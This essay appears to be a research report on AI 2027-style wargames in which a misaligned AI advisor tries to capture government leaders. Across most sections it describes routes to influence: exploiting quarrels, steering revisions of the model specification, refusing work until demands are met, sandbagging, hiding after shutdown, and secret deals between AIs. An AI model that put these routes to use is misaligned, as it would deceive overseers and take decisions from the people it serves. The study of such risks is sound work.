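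Swapping the roles also changes the bargaining. When the United States proposes a pause, it can otherwise keep racing and probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the pause, it has less computing power and international influence to bargain with. Even if China is ahead on safety, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that do not care about takeover risk.

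The humans won easily in the Plan A game and the AIs won easily in Optimal China. Each was run only once, so the difference could come from the bargaining position, the players or the AI's goals. These variants are useful for studying capture because the organisers brief one government to be careful. If an AI player can still influence that government, careless leadership is not the explanation. If it can't, the result shows that caution helps in the game, but not that a real government would be so cautious.

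### Giving the AI player a real specification

One of the AI's goals in the Optimal China game was to follow its model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave, so the players used OpenAI's current one as a reference. To the extent that the AI wanted to comply, it followed principles such as human rights first and then its system prompt, the standing instructions written by whoever deploys the model.

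A real document makes the AI player's choices less arbitrary and gives the other players something to hold the AI to. A chief of staff could object that a piece of advice breaks the published rules. Using a real document also makes control of the system prompt valuable. During a power struggle at the American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. A game about advisors could raise the same question of whether the president's own staff or the company writes the prompt for her AI.

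The disadvantage is that the AI player has to interpret a long document quickly, and OpenAI wrote it for present systems, not for one that advises a government during a crisis. A one-page summary, agreed before play, would be easier to use but would lose some of the ambiguities that a clever advisor might exploit.

### How many AIs to represent

In the Optimal China game, the AI player often had AIs with different system prompts conflict with one another. This led to an online discussion of how many separate AIs such a game should have. One commenter expected future AIs to get many of their goals from their prompts and the software around them, with the specification acting mostly as a limit. On this view, copies of one model can have different goals. There could be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and a game with one to four AIs leaves out most of that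 variety.

A participant replied that computing power is very unevenly spread. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same prompt, and they made up 20 per cent of all AIs at first and a little over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so it was reasonable to represent one to four main factions, plus minor AIs that could cause trouble or shout warnings.

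The reply makes a good case for the overall balance of power, but computing power is a poor guide to who influences a president. One small AI that her staff trust could change her mind by pointing out what the main advisor has left out. The players tried to include such systems. The public had access to the most advanced models for part of the game. This made little difference to the outcome, but the original player thought it could have if there had been a pause.

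Having one person play every AI requires fewer players and suits a scenario in which the copies cooperate, but that person then decides alone whether the president's second AI will expose the first. If that possibility matters to the organisers, they should give the second system its own player and its own value draw. The two players might then compete for the president's trust, or find that their goals are compatible and make a deal. With more than two or three AI players, the other players would have trouble keeping track of which system had told them what.

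### The planned online version

All these arrangements need a skilled facilitator and a room full of people for an afternoon. The project has sought a developer for an online version in which language models could play the other characters, so that nobody would have to facilitate. It hoped that millions of people would eventually play this version, and expected it to look very different from the in-person game. In comments on the funding appeal, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project listed an online game between people, an online game with language models, and a board game as possible products.

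No online version appears to have come out by October 2026. In a description written after *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says it is developing tabletop exercises for decision-makers. Meanwhile, Contrary Research offers a similar game, inspired by *AI 2027*, in which five teams of people submit their decisions privately and an AI game master processes them all at once and narrates what happens. The game uses no dice.

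An online game could record every message between advisor and president, which is very hard to do in a crowded room. Those records could reveal something about human leaders if a person plays the president and a model gives the advice, since they could show how people respond to it. If the person instead plays the AI and advises a model, the records would show only how that model responds.

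## What AI players did to gain influence over leaders

Outsiders know about AI players' methods mostly from players' written recollections, often a few sentences in a comment on someone else's post. The players rarely quote what the AI told a leader, and some describe a takeover or a standoff without the conversations that led to it. Their accounts still describe a range of methods, some of which had little to do with persuasion.

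### Adler's run

In the run where Adler played the AI, other players asked it for advice about superintelligence. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the participants drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security, and that a member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated.

An AI that puts its own survival first, as Adler's did, has a stake in what people believe about superintelligence, because those beliefs affect whether they let it train its successor. A president who asks it about superintelligence is like one who asks a company whether it needs regulating, since both are consulting an interested party.

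A second player had the role of an AI held by China, which turned the game into a contest between the AIs. In a game like that, an American president can't easily tell why her AI keeps warning her about the Chinese one. The threat may be real, but her fear of it may also make her depend more on her own AI.

The requests for advice are evidence that players relied on the AI, which is the first step in the claim about capture, but they don't show that the answers changed what anyone did. As the AI player, Adler was well placed to know what his AI was trying to achieve, but he could only guess why a president agreed to something.

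### A pause in one game and a takeover in another

According to the player who played in both Plan A and Optimal China, the humans won Plan A because the pause succeeded. China's counterproposal failed. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

To prevent that pause, an AI advisor would have had to change the position of a government that was already worried about AI and had the support of other countries. The player does not mention any attempt to do so. The American leaders may have resisted the AI's advice, or the AI player may never have tried to change their minds.

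In Optimal China, the AIs won easily. The main AI sought power eagerly but within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its misalignment because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. The player thinks the real world also lacks good tests for power-seeking and persuasion, because realistic test situations are hard to build.

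This matters for capture because test results are one of the few kinds of evidence about an advisor that don't come from the advisor. The company could truthfully have told the president that its model had passed, and she would then have had little reason to ask what the tests left out.

The humans in this game were also fighting each other, and at one point conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. That made Taiwan, the largest producer of new AI chips, suddenly more important. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month, destroying 70 units raises a month of Taiwan's production from 3 to 10 per cent of the world's stock. A shock like this gives leaders an urgent new problem and a reason to consult whoever can work through it fastest.

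The player said Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. Another participant wanted to see whether China could win by pushing for a deal early. China's weak starting position may explain the AIs' victory as much as their influence over leaders does.

### The routes to influence

These games and a few others suggest seven ways for an AI to gain influence over leaders. Players saw some of these happen, while others are conclusions a player drew afterwards or descriptions too general to tie to one event.

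| Route | Game | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders ask the AI for advice | Adler's run | Seen in play |
| Rivals' use of AI advisors makes it costly to go without | Optimal China | A player's conclusion afterwards |
| The AI exploits conflicts between people | Optimal China | Reported as a pattern, with no specific case |
| People under the AI's influence rewrite the model specification | Optimal China | A player's conclusion afterwards |
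| AIs bargain with each other | Adler's run and Optimal China | Rivalry between AIs seen in play; bargaining inferred from it |
| Whoever writes the system prompt gains power | Optimal China | Seen in play |
| The AI refuses to work until leaders meet its demands | Another game based on *AI 2027* | Seen in play |

The first route to influence is answering leaders' questions, which requires no trick. The second is leaders' need for AI advisors, which might keep them asking even after they become suspicious. The Optimal China player concluded that, past a certain level of capability, everyone of strategic importance must have such advisors.

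The reasoning resembles that of an arms race. Suppose two governments are negotiating, and each has an even chance of getting the better deal. If only one uses an AI advisor, its chance rises to 70 per cent. If both do, each is back to 50 per cent, and both now take advice from a system that may have aims of its own. Each government still has a better chance with an advisor than without one, whatever the other does.

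In a game, this pressure would show when a president says she distrusts her AI but consults it anyway. During the debrief, organisers could ask leader players whether they ever wanted to stop consulting their AI and what kept them from stopping. A president who does stop is still exposed to AI influence if her ministers and the foreign leaders she deals with keep taking advice from AIs.

The player reports that the AIs used any conflict between people to advance their goals. In an invented example, two officials disagree about whether to strike a rival's data centres, and each privately asks the AI for arguments. The AI could help both while steering each towards a version of the plan that put the AI in charge of the defences. Neither official would want to show the other what the AI had written, so nobody would notice that both versions gave it this role. Optimal China offered similar opportunities,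 including a power struggle at an American AI company.

An AI advisor can gain influence from such quarrels without starting them or taking a side. This is hard to detect, because a leader who asks who caused a quarrel will correctly conclude that it wasn't the AI.

#### Rewriting the specification

The route through the model specification is the least obvious because it begins with an obedient AI. The player describes an AI that is misaligned but follows its specification and lets people correct it or shut it down (it is "corrigible"). Such an AI looks fairly safe, since its own values have little effect as long as the specification forbids acting on them.

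People can change the document, though, and they may take the AI's advice when they do. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The AI follows its specification, and officials and company staff come to trust it.
2. Its advice gradually shifts their views on what an AI should be allowed to do.
3. They revise the specification to match their new views.
4. The AI follows the revised document, which now reflects its own values.

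The AI never breaks a rule. It might argue, for example, that a duty to accept shutdown is dangerous during a cyberattack because an enemy could fake the order. If the company then adds an exception for emergencies and the AI later helps decide what counts as one, the AI gains influence over when the safeguard applies.

The player writes that persuasion "can" have this effect but does not describe a specific revision that anyone made during play, so the claim is best treated as an inference. Organisers could still keep a simple record of each change to the AI's instructions, who proposed it and whether the AI had recommended it first.

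As a remedy, the player suggested erring on the side of a stronger form of corrigibility, in which the AI also avoids undue influence on its users. Deciding what counts as undue is hard. An advisor that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so the specification would have to distinguish persuading people with good reasons from persuading them in the AI's own favour. An AI can do both at once when it has good reasons for a step that also helps it.

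#### AIs that deal with each other

AIs were rivals in both Adler's run and Optimal China. This rivalry may help leaders, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's faults, but a president loses that check if the AIs reach a deal. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, asks in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* whether AIs could make every trade that benefits both sides. He also asks whether they could enforce a treaty by agreeing to edit each other's weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so that each would want to comply. Human governments have no equivalent method, so they watch each other for cheating after they sign a treaty.

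People playing AIs can break their promises to each other, just as those playing presidents can. To represent Alexander's idea, a facilitator could enforce deals between AI players while letting players break any human deal. That would give the AIs a large advantage, and the organisers would have to remember that their own rule created it.

#### Who writes the prompt

In the power struggle in Optimal China, whoever wrote the system prompt could direct a system that many other people relied on. Alexander similarly says that whoever controls an AI with superhuman persuasive ability has unprecedented political power.

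The immediate winner is a person, so this is misuse of an AI rather than capture by one. But a misaligned AI could exploit the struggle, because each faction wants its help and it can favour the one likely to give it the loosest instructions. The player does not report that the AI did this. If it happened in a later game, the faction's leader would probably believe he was in control, because he would be typing the instructions.

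#### Refusing to work

A player in another game based on *AI 2027* describes an AI that made demands instead of giving advice. After the Trump administration took over the leading American company, the American AI refused to continue developing AI capabilities until people it trusted were in power. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress because the race was still on.

According to a further comment, apparently about the same game, the AI was following its specification and cared about a good future for humanity, but didn't trust the new leadership to do the same. The commenter thought the game was unrealistic because it began with an optimistic mix of values, in which the AI combined loyalty to its specification with a short-sighted tendency to exploit flaws in how its developers rewarded it.

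This kind of pressure works even if the leader believes nothing the AI says, as long as she needs its work more than she minds its terms. It is also far more visible than slanted advice, because everyone knows what the AI wants and can discuss whether to give in. The player does not say whether the government gave in.

If it had, an AI with good intentions would have decided who ran a major company, and people who share the AI's judgement might welcome that. Organisers would have to decide whether to count this outcome as capture. It fits the definition of capture because the government's decision would have served the AI's goals over the government's own, even though most discussions of capture assume that the AI is hostile.

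### How persuasive the AI had to be

The Optimal China player claims that an AI can take over the world by persuasion early in the game, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. If the player is right, the dangerous period begins well before an AI can talk anyone into anything, which is the scenario behind most worries about AI persuasion.

The claim is more plausible than it sounds because it depends mainly on access. When every important person already consults the same AI, it can speak to all of them and keep track of what each has been told. An equally talented human lobbyist would need thousands of meetings to do the same. The AI also gets many attempts to shift decisions, most of which may be small.

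The player adds that real AIs may not be as persuasive as those in the tabletop exercises, so the claim is about what happens in the games. But the player thinks it very possible that real AIs will both follow their specifications and be highly persuasive, and this combination makes the specification route dangerous.

Alexander treats persuasion as an ordinary human ability that some people have more of than others. He argues that an AI that only matched the best humans would still combine the abilities of a charming politician, a strategist and a celebrity, and he sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The most charismatic living person is the extreme of a bell curve, and how extreme that person is depends on how many people there are, so it would be a strange coincidence if the best of a few billion people were exactly at the limit of what is possible.

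He compares this with running. If physics had capped human speed at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would be bunched together at that speed. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human maximum, but it doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is. The comparison also leaves out that a listener can walk away or ask a colleague. Alexander and his co-authors predicted superhuman persuasion only weakly.

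The claim about early takeover also raises a problem for the strategy that won in Plan A. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the published version of that strategy, *AI 2040*, has a deal with China that holds off superintelligence until 2040. AI still transforms the economy in the meantime, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Leaders would probably rely on AI for much of their staff work. If an AI needs only good access to leaders and near-human persuasive skill to take over, a long pause could give it years with both. The deal allows a decade of safety research, but that research would have to make AI advisors trustworthy while leaders were already using them.

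### Games in which influence failed or was unnecessary

In some games, the AI did not need a leader's trust. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by a participant, describes a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*. Many well-known AI thinkers and current and former senior government figures attended. The AI rebelled openly, which gave the players the clearest warning they could have hoped for, and they responded by shutting AI down internationally and unplugging all the servers.

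The players still lost, by their own assessment, because their unanimous and drastic response came too late. It took a few months to lock everything down properly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers. At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand its power. They thought it might use hacking or social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or help. They did not play this out, so the game provides no evidence that the AI could have fooled anyone.

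The participant thinks the players made things worse by also switching off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. If a leader who fears capture gets rid of all her AI advisors, none of them can mislead her, but she also loses the systems that might find a hidden rogue AI. If she keeps them, she may have to let them act without waiting for her approval, because a rogue AI would act faster than people can.

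One optimistic answer is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. If researchers learn to align AI, the aligned systems can copy any strategy a rogue one might use, so the outcome should depend on which side has more resources. The participant is sceptical because this seems to require a perfectly aligned AI that never has to worry about its own creations going rogue. If Christiano is right, the players in the Washington game made a mistake by shutting down AIs that could have helped them, but if he is wrong, keeping those AIs running might only have given the players more than one rogue AI to deal with.

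In another story, told by someone who heard about the game secondhand, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever the Western governments tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. This horrified the other Western players, who assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the person playing the AI explained that they had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with AGI.

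This second-hand anecdote is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but it illustrates a problem with scoring. An organiser who counted how often leaders rejected the AI's guidance might record this run as a success for human caution, even though the players had misjudged a well-meaning AI. The AI was also unusually candid, which seems to have made matters worse.

In another exercise, all the AIs were misaligned but still largely refused to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever more capable successors. They didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences, a concern they shared with cautious humans, so their interests briefly matched those of anyone who wanted to slow down.

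Readers disagreed about whether real AIs would behave this way. One argued that AIs would face the same pressures to race as humans. An AI might reason that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead anyway. Its training might also favour convenient beliefs, such as that current methods are good enough to align its successor. Another reader thought the refusal made sense only if aligning a successor is close to impossible. If the problem is only slightly too hard for humans, a somewhat smarter AI could solve it and then proceed.

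Whoever is right about the episode, a misaligned AI that fears its successors would advise the president to slow down, as a careful human advisor might. Leader players who expect a hostile AI to push for speed would take this caution as a sign of good intentions. They might then trust the AI on a different question, such as who should be in charge during the pause.

The most telling negative report concerns the games played before or around the publication of *AI 2027*. A reader asked why Agent-4, the misaligned AI in that story, doesn't do more to avoid being shut down. The reader suggested that Agent-4 could plant a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal it. It could also influence politics, for instance by leaking the misdeeds of staff who favoured caution or by giving better advice to the faction that wanted to speed up.

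Someone from the team that ran the games replied that no AI player had used these strategies, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. By this person's recollection, then, no AI player had tried to tilt a dispute by giving one side better advice, which is among the simplest things a misaligned advisor could do. The team member found the strategies plausible, though not necessarily low-risk, and called the objection the best the team had received so far.

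Organisers could put such options in the AI player's briefing. Players who wouldn't have thought of them could then try them, which would produce more attempts to study, but those attempts would not be evidence that people think of the options unprompted.

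## Deciding whether an attempt at persuasion succeeds

The method of adjudication can decide whether a run ends in capture, even if the AI player's argument is the same each time. In a hypothetical round, the AI player asks the president to let the AI run the country's cyber defences, and makes a good case. If the president's player decides for herself, she may refuse because she has read *AI 2027* and expects a trick. If the facilitator rolls a die and a 5 or 6 means yes, the president agrees one time in three, however good the case was. A facilitator who rules without dice will go by how persuasive he thinks such an AI would be. If the group leaves the question until the debrief, the players will probably fall back on what they believed before the game.

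The UK government's *Wargaming Handbook* calls adjudication "of primary importance" among the features that distinguish one wargame from another. In free adjudication, the adjudicators use their professional judgement, and in rigid adjudication they follow fixed rules and data. Semi-rigid adjudication allows them to overrule the rules, while consensual adjudication follows the collective opinion of players and adjudicators. A game about advice is nearly all role play, which tends to lead to free or consensual adjudication.

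Wargamers also know much more about combat than about persuasion. Mouat (2025), who heads a British military school of wargaming, writes in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* that trials and service records can supply the odds for a missile or a marksman. But Mouat lists politics, influence and deeply held beliefs as "unmeasurable". The British *Influence Wargaming Handbook* similarly describes the treatment of influence in wargames as of "more variable quality" than that of combat. Organisers of a game about AI advice therefore have few tested rules for persuasion to borrow.

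### The leader player simply reacts

Letting the leader player react is the only method in which the AI player has to change a real person's mind. The reaction depends on both what the AI says and what the chief of staff says against it.

A player in the role of president knows she is in a game, and her decision has no real consequences for her. She may resist because she expects betrayal, or agree because that makes the game more enjoyable. Organisers can detect some of this by having her write down her decision before the AI speaks and again afterwards. If she already planned to agree, the AI did not persuade her. If she explains in the debrief that she agreed to see what would happen, her decision is weak evidence of how a real president would respond. Another sign that the game setting affected the result is that one player agrees and the next refuses after hearing nearly the same argument.

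The AI-box games are an early and unusually pure case of free reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, kept meeting people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe in a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. They could not imagine anything it might say that would make them release it. In March 2002 he offered to play the AI in a private chat with one of these people as the gatekeeper, and to pay him $10 if he did not let the AI out. Yudkowsky played a second gatekeeper that July for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out.

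Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may resist by any means, including flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI's player may lie and may promise anything inside the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- If the gatekeeper runs a test on the AI, the AI's player supplies the result.
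- Only a knowing and voluntary release counts.
- Neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he later played three more games, after people began offering him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped, which left him with three wins in five games. The higher stakes may have made the gatekeepers harder to persuade, though five games are far too few to tell. If they did, tabletop exercises could overstate how easily a president would be persuaded, because the player in that role loses nothing by giving way.

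Others have reported wins for the AI too. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper who had thought losing was impossible describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours. But Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, calls AI victories the exception among a great many games. A commenter who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether people don't bother to report such a predictable result. If so, the AI could seem to win far more often than it does. For example, if the AI wins 5 games in 100, and players report every win but only one loss in five, readers will see 5 wins and 19 losses and put its win rate at about 21 per cent.

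The more serious objection is that the players withhold the transcripts. Yudkowsky withholds his because he thinks readers would say the winning argument would never have worked on them, when a different argument might have. Critics reply that without a transcript nobody can tell what happened. The gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or announced a release to make people take AI risk seriously. One commenter proposed that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether such explanations fit. In a similar check, another person read the log of a game that Tuxedage won and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules.

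Both sides have a point, since the housemates' gatekeeper also said that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they show that some people are wrong to feel sure they can't be talked into something.

The AI-box experiment also differs from a president's office in ways that affect what the rules should be. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without a committee or a call to a friend. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape has not lost, but an AI advisor would most likely capture a leader through small concessions of that kind. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee whose members the AI can approach in secret, and with a judge who checks the chat for gifts like the blueprint, but he left others to try them. He also mentioned that the gatekeeper could play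 the president of the United States.

After thinking it over, Tuxedage's gatekeeper no longer agreed with his decision. A president might also change her mind by the next morning. Organisers could therefore count a concession only if the player acting as leader lets it stand in the following round, after she has had time to talk to her staff.

### Dice decide

Rolling dice keeps the leader player's mood from affecting the result, but someone still has to choose the odds. In an invented example, a president consults her AI advisor once in each of eight rounds, and each time it tries to move a decision its way. The facilitator rolls one die, and persuasion succeeds on a 5 or 6, the same threshold used for players' actions in the Intelligence Rising slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. Each attempt fails two times in three, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (2/3)^8, or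 about 96 per cent. If persuasion instead requires a double six on two dice, the chance falls to 1 − (35/36)^8, or about 20 per cent.

If a single success counts as capture, the organisers decide before anyone speaks whether capture is nearly certain or has a one in five chance. They can shift the result just as far by changing how many successes capture requires.

| Successes needed in eight rounds | 5 or 6 on one die | 6 on one die | Double six |
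|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 77% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 53% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 26% | 3% | under 0.01% |

Persuading a leader to connect the AI to military networks might be enough on its own to count as capture, while winning four small concessions on tariffs and appointments might not.

The table is also based on the unrealistic assumption that attempts are independent. A president who catches her advisor slanting the facts will probably stop listening. If a roll of 1 exposes the advisor and permanently ends its influence, while 5 and 6 still succeed, the chance of at least one success before exposure falls from 96 to 66 per cent, and the chance of at least three falls from 53 to 25 per cent. An advisor that earns trust with each success would succeed more often than the table shows.

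Wargamers often adjust a roll for circumstances. In Mouat's example, a marksman gains a point for short range and loses one if the target is in cover. A game about advice could subtract a point whenever the chief of staff objects. With a threshold of 5, an objection in every round would lower the chance of at least one success from 96 to 77 per cent. This lets the human advisor affect the result, but the organisers again have to guess the size of the adjustment.

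The clearest problem with using dice to decide whether persuasion succeeds is that the results merely repeat the odds. If 19 of 20 runs end in capture under the 96 per cent rule, the organisers have learned only that the dice matched the rule. Weak arguments will also succeed as often as strong ones. A leader player whom the dice have "persuaded" has to act on a belief she doesn't hold. She may quietly reverse the decision at the first opportunity, or say in the debrief that she would never have agreed. Dice are better suited to questions of fact in the story, such as whether an aide who checks the advisor's claim finds the error.

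### The facilitator rules

A facilitator can take account of things that no table of odds includes, such as a promise the AI made two rounds earlier. According to Turnitsa's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (2016), the strength of free adjudication is that it can deal with situations the rules did not foresee. Its weaknesses are that it takes a lot of time and labour, and that referees bring their own opinions and biases.

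Downes-Martin (2013) goes further in *Adjudication*, arguing that game designers treat adjudicators as impartial when they are really the dominant players. He thinks the usual adjudication methods become unreliable for new problems with little data, especially when the purpose is to explore a problem rather than teach a familiar one. An AI that advises a president is such a problem. If a facilitator believes that any advanced AI could persuade a leader, the AI will succeed in the games they run, and participants may mistake the facilitator's assumption for a finding.

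To check how much rulings depend on the facilitator, organisers could write up ten attempts at persuasion from earlier runs and have three facilitators rule on each one separately. If all three agree on only four of the ten, the result of a run depends heavily on who was in charge. Rulings that increasingly favour the AI during a run are another warning sign, unless the facilitator announced beforehand that the AI's abilities would grow.

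Military games about influence partly solve the problem of judging persuasion by having people argue about the odds before anyone rolls dice. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame*, by Paul, Welch and colleagues, is the rulebook for RAND's game for training information officers. Teams argue for their own actions and against their opponents', and expert judges then settle the outcome with a structured process and dice. *Influence Wargame Brief* (Odum, 2025) describes a game in which the acting player makes a case and gives a numerical estimate of the chance of success. The opponent cross-examines and gives a second estimate, and three judges settle the difference and oversee the roll. The judges also decide the size of the effect, which can be extra strong or can backfire.

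In a game about AI advice, the AI player might claim a 60 per cent chance of persuading the president, the chief of staff might say 20, and the judges might settle on 35. Figures are better than words here because, as Mouat points out, English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. But if the players argue openly, the AI player has to explain the trick in front of the person it is meant to fool. The judges would need to hear the argument in private, with an organiser arguing against the AI player.

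### The group agrees at the end

Some games leave the outcome open until the players discuss how the story would have continued. One example is the Washington game in which players unplugged every server. The participant reports it as a loss because the players largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably win, and mentions no roll or ruling.

The players had to judge whether the hidden copy would stay hidden, whether it could trick or hack its way to more computers, and whether it could turn those into power before anyone noticed. If a player gives each of these an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three is only about 51 per cent. The answers also depend on how intelligent the AI was, a question the participant raises and leaves open.

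The participant describes the idea that a single rogue superintelligence means the end of the game as the classic view of AI risk, so the AI thinkers among the players may have held that verdict before they arrived. Organisers could check by asking everyone for a written estimate before play begins and another before the final discussion. If the group's verdict matches the first set of estimates, the game probably changed few minds. Organisers might also learn from the estimates that two or three sceptics had kept quiet in front of senior colleagues.

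If there is time, it is better to keep playing. The hidden AI could have tried to talk one official into plugging in a server, and that official's player would have been free to say no. Group agreement works reasonably well for listing what might happen next, but it is the weakest of the four ways to decide whether persuasion worked, because no player has to be persuaded.

In a game meant to produce evidence about capture, the person playing the leader should decide whether she is convinced, dice should determine whether a check uncovers a lie, and the facilitator should rule only on what happens in the rest of the game world. Organisers may still need odds that an attempt at persuasion succeeds, for instance when nobody is playing the foreign leader whom the AI is also advising, and they then need a source for those odds.

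### What could set the number

Persuasion experiments are the obvious place to look for a way to measure success. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four, with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

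The human persuaders were skilled and had incentives to do well. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AIs moved them a further 4.6 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved people 6.9 points, and the AIs exceeded that by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

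The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study its replies narrowed the gap only somewhat. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A person playing the AI in a game is also limited to human speed and length, which is a reason to set the odds of success somewhat higher than the player's own performance would suggest. However, the Optimal China player doubts that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

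One result could almost be used directly to set the odds of a dice roll. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for different groups of human persuaders. Rolling a 5 or 6 on one die, a one-in-three chance, is therefore close to the success rate of the better human groups. However, some people may have switched without being persuaded, since people's survey answers can vary from one time to the next.

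At these rates, the one-success rule barely separates the AI from human persuaders in the eight-round example. The AI would have a probability of over 99 per cent of succeeding at least once, and the humans 89 to 96 per cent. If capture requires four successes, the AI's probability falls to 59 per cent and the humans' to between 10 and 27 per cent. The four-success rule is therefore better for organisers who want to know whether an unusually persuasive advisor is more dangerous than an ordinary lobbyist.

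Experiments on serving officials or other elites are hard to find. The nearest substitute is an online game, described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), in which ordinary people act as city managers. They make a forecast, receive advice from one of two kinds of AI or from a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. In one part, they can consult an optional AI only by typing in a code before time runs out, which helps distinguish wanting advice from merely using what is on the screen. A tabletop exercise could copy both features by recording the president's view before and after the advice, and by making each consultation take some of her time. However, making a forecast about a city is very different from deciding to hand over power.

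Organisers also need to know how often honest advice changes a decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on decisions in 30 different settings. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed did not expect. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect. A president who changes her mind after consulting an AI is therefore doing what people ordinarily do, and a game that scores every change of mind as successful manipulation will overestimate how often manipulation succeeds.

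### From one conversation to months of advice

All these figures come from short encounters with members of the public who had little at stake. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A president whose mind changed in one conversation might also drift back, but any irreversible decision she had already signed would stand.

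An AI advisor would speak to the president every day. It could repeat its argument before the effect faded, wait until events made the argument look good, and build a record of being right about other things. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future research, so nobody knows whether the effects add up or level off. They also found that people were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A president's staff could check more claims than a survey participant can in a quarter of an hour, provided they don't use the same AI to check them.

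The president has other protections. She hears from people whose careers depend on spotting bad advice, and some of them want the opposite of what the AI recommends. She usually knows more about the issue than the people in the experiments did, and the AIs' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among better-informed people, though it did not vanish. She also knows that her advisor is an AI, and she may hold a view that her party has defended for years. But the persuaders in the experiments argued openly for one position, while a captured president would believe that her advisor was working for her.

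Some of these differences would raise the odds of persuasion and others would lower them, and no published result shows which effect is larger. An organiser therefore can't honestly convert 48 per cent into the odds of moving a president. It is more defensible to pick a low and a high figure, say a roll of double six and a roll of 5 or 6, work out the chance of capture under each before the game, and publish both. If capture is likely at one figure and rare at the other, readers will know that the result depends on a number nobody has measured.

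## Putting language models in the advisor's or the leader's role

If a language model plays the advisor, the person playing the president reads advice written by an actual AI. The organisers can also reuse the same model and instructions in the next run, which makes the advisor more consistent than a human playing the AI could be.

When a language model plays the advisor or the leader, the results apply to that particular model under the instructions it was given. Most of the games below used models released before 2026, which are weaker than today's best. The instructions matter as much as the model. If a model seeks power in secret because the organisers told it to, the game shows that it can do so, but not that it would do so unasked.

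Researchers have given human players a model as an assistant, had a model replace the leaders or their council, and told people in survey experiments that a piece of advice came from an AI. They can test influence on a leader only when a human makes the decision, but the other designs can still show what kind of advice a model tends to give.

### A model beside human players

In April 2025 the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, ran a game for six people with AI assistants. The players had to work out a strategic response to a crisis between countries with invented names. They used Snow Globe, In-Q-Tel's system for open-ended wargames, and the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

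Each player chose an assistant from six personas, written descriptions of a temperament that the software gives to the model. The pacifist preferred the least aggressive course and the aggressor the most aggressive. The tactician concentrated on immediate problems and the strategist on long-term ones. Of the other two, one offered detailed plans and the other kept to overall goals.

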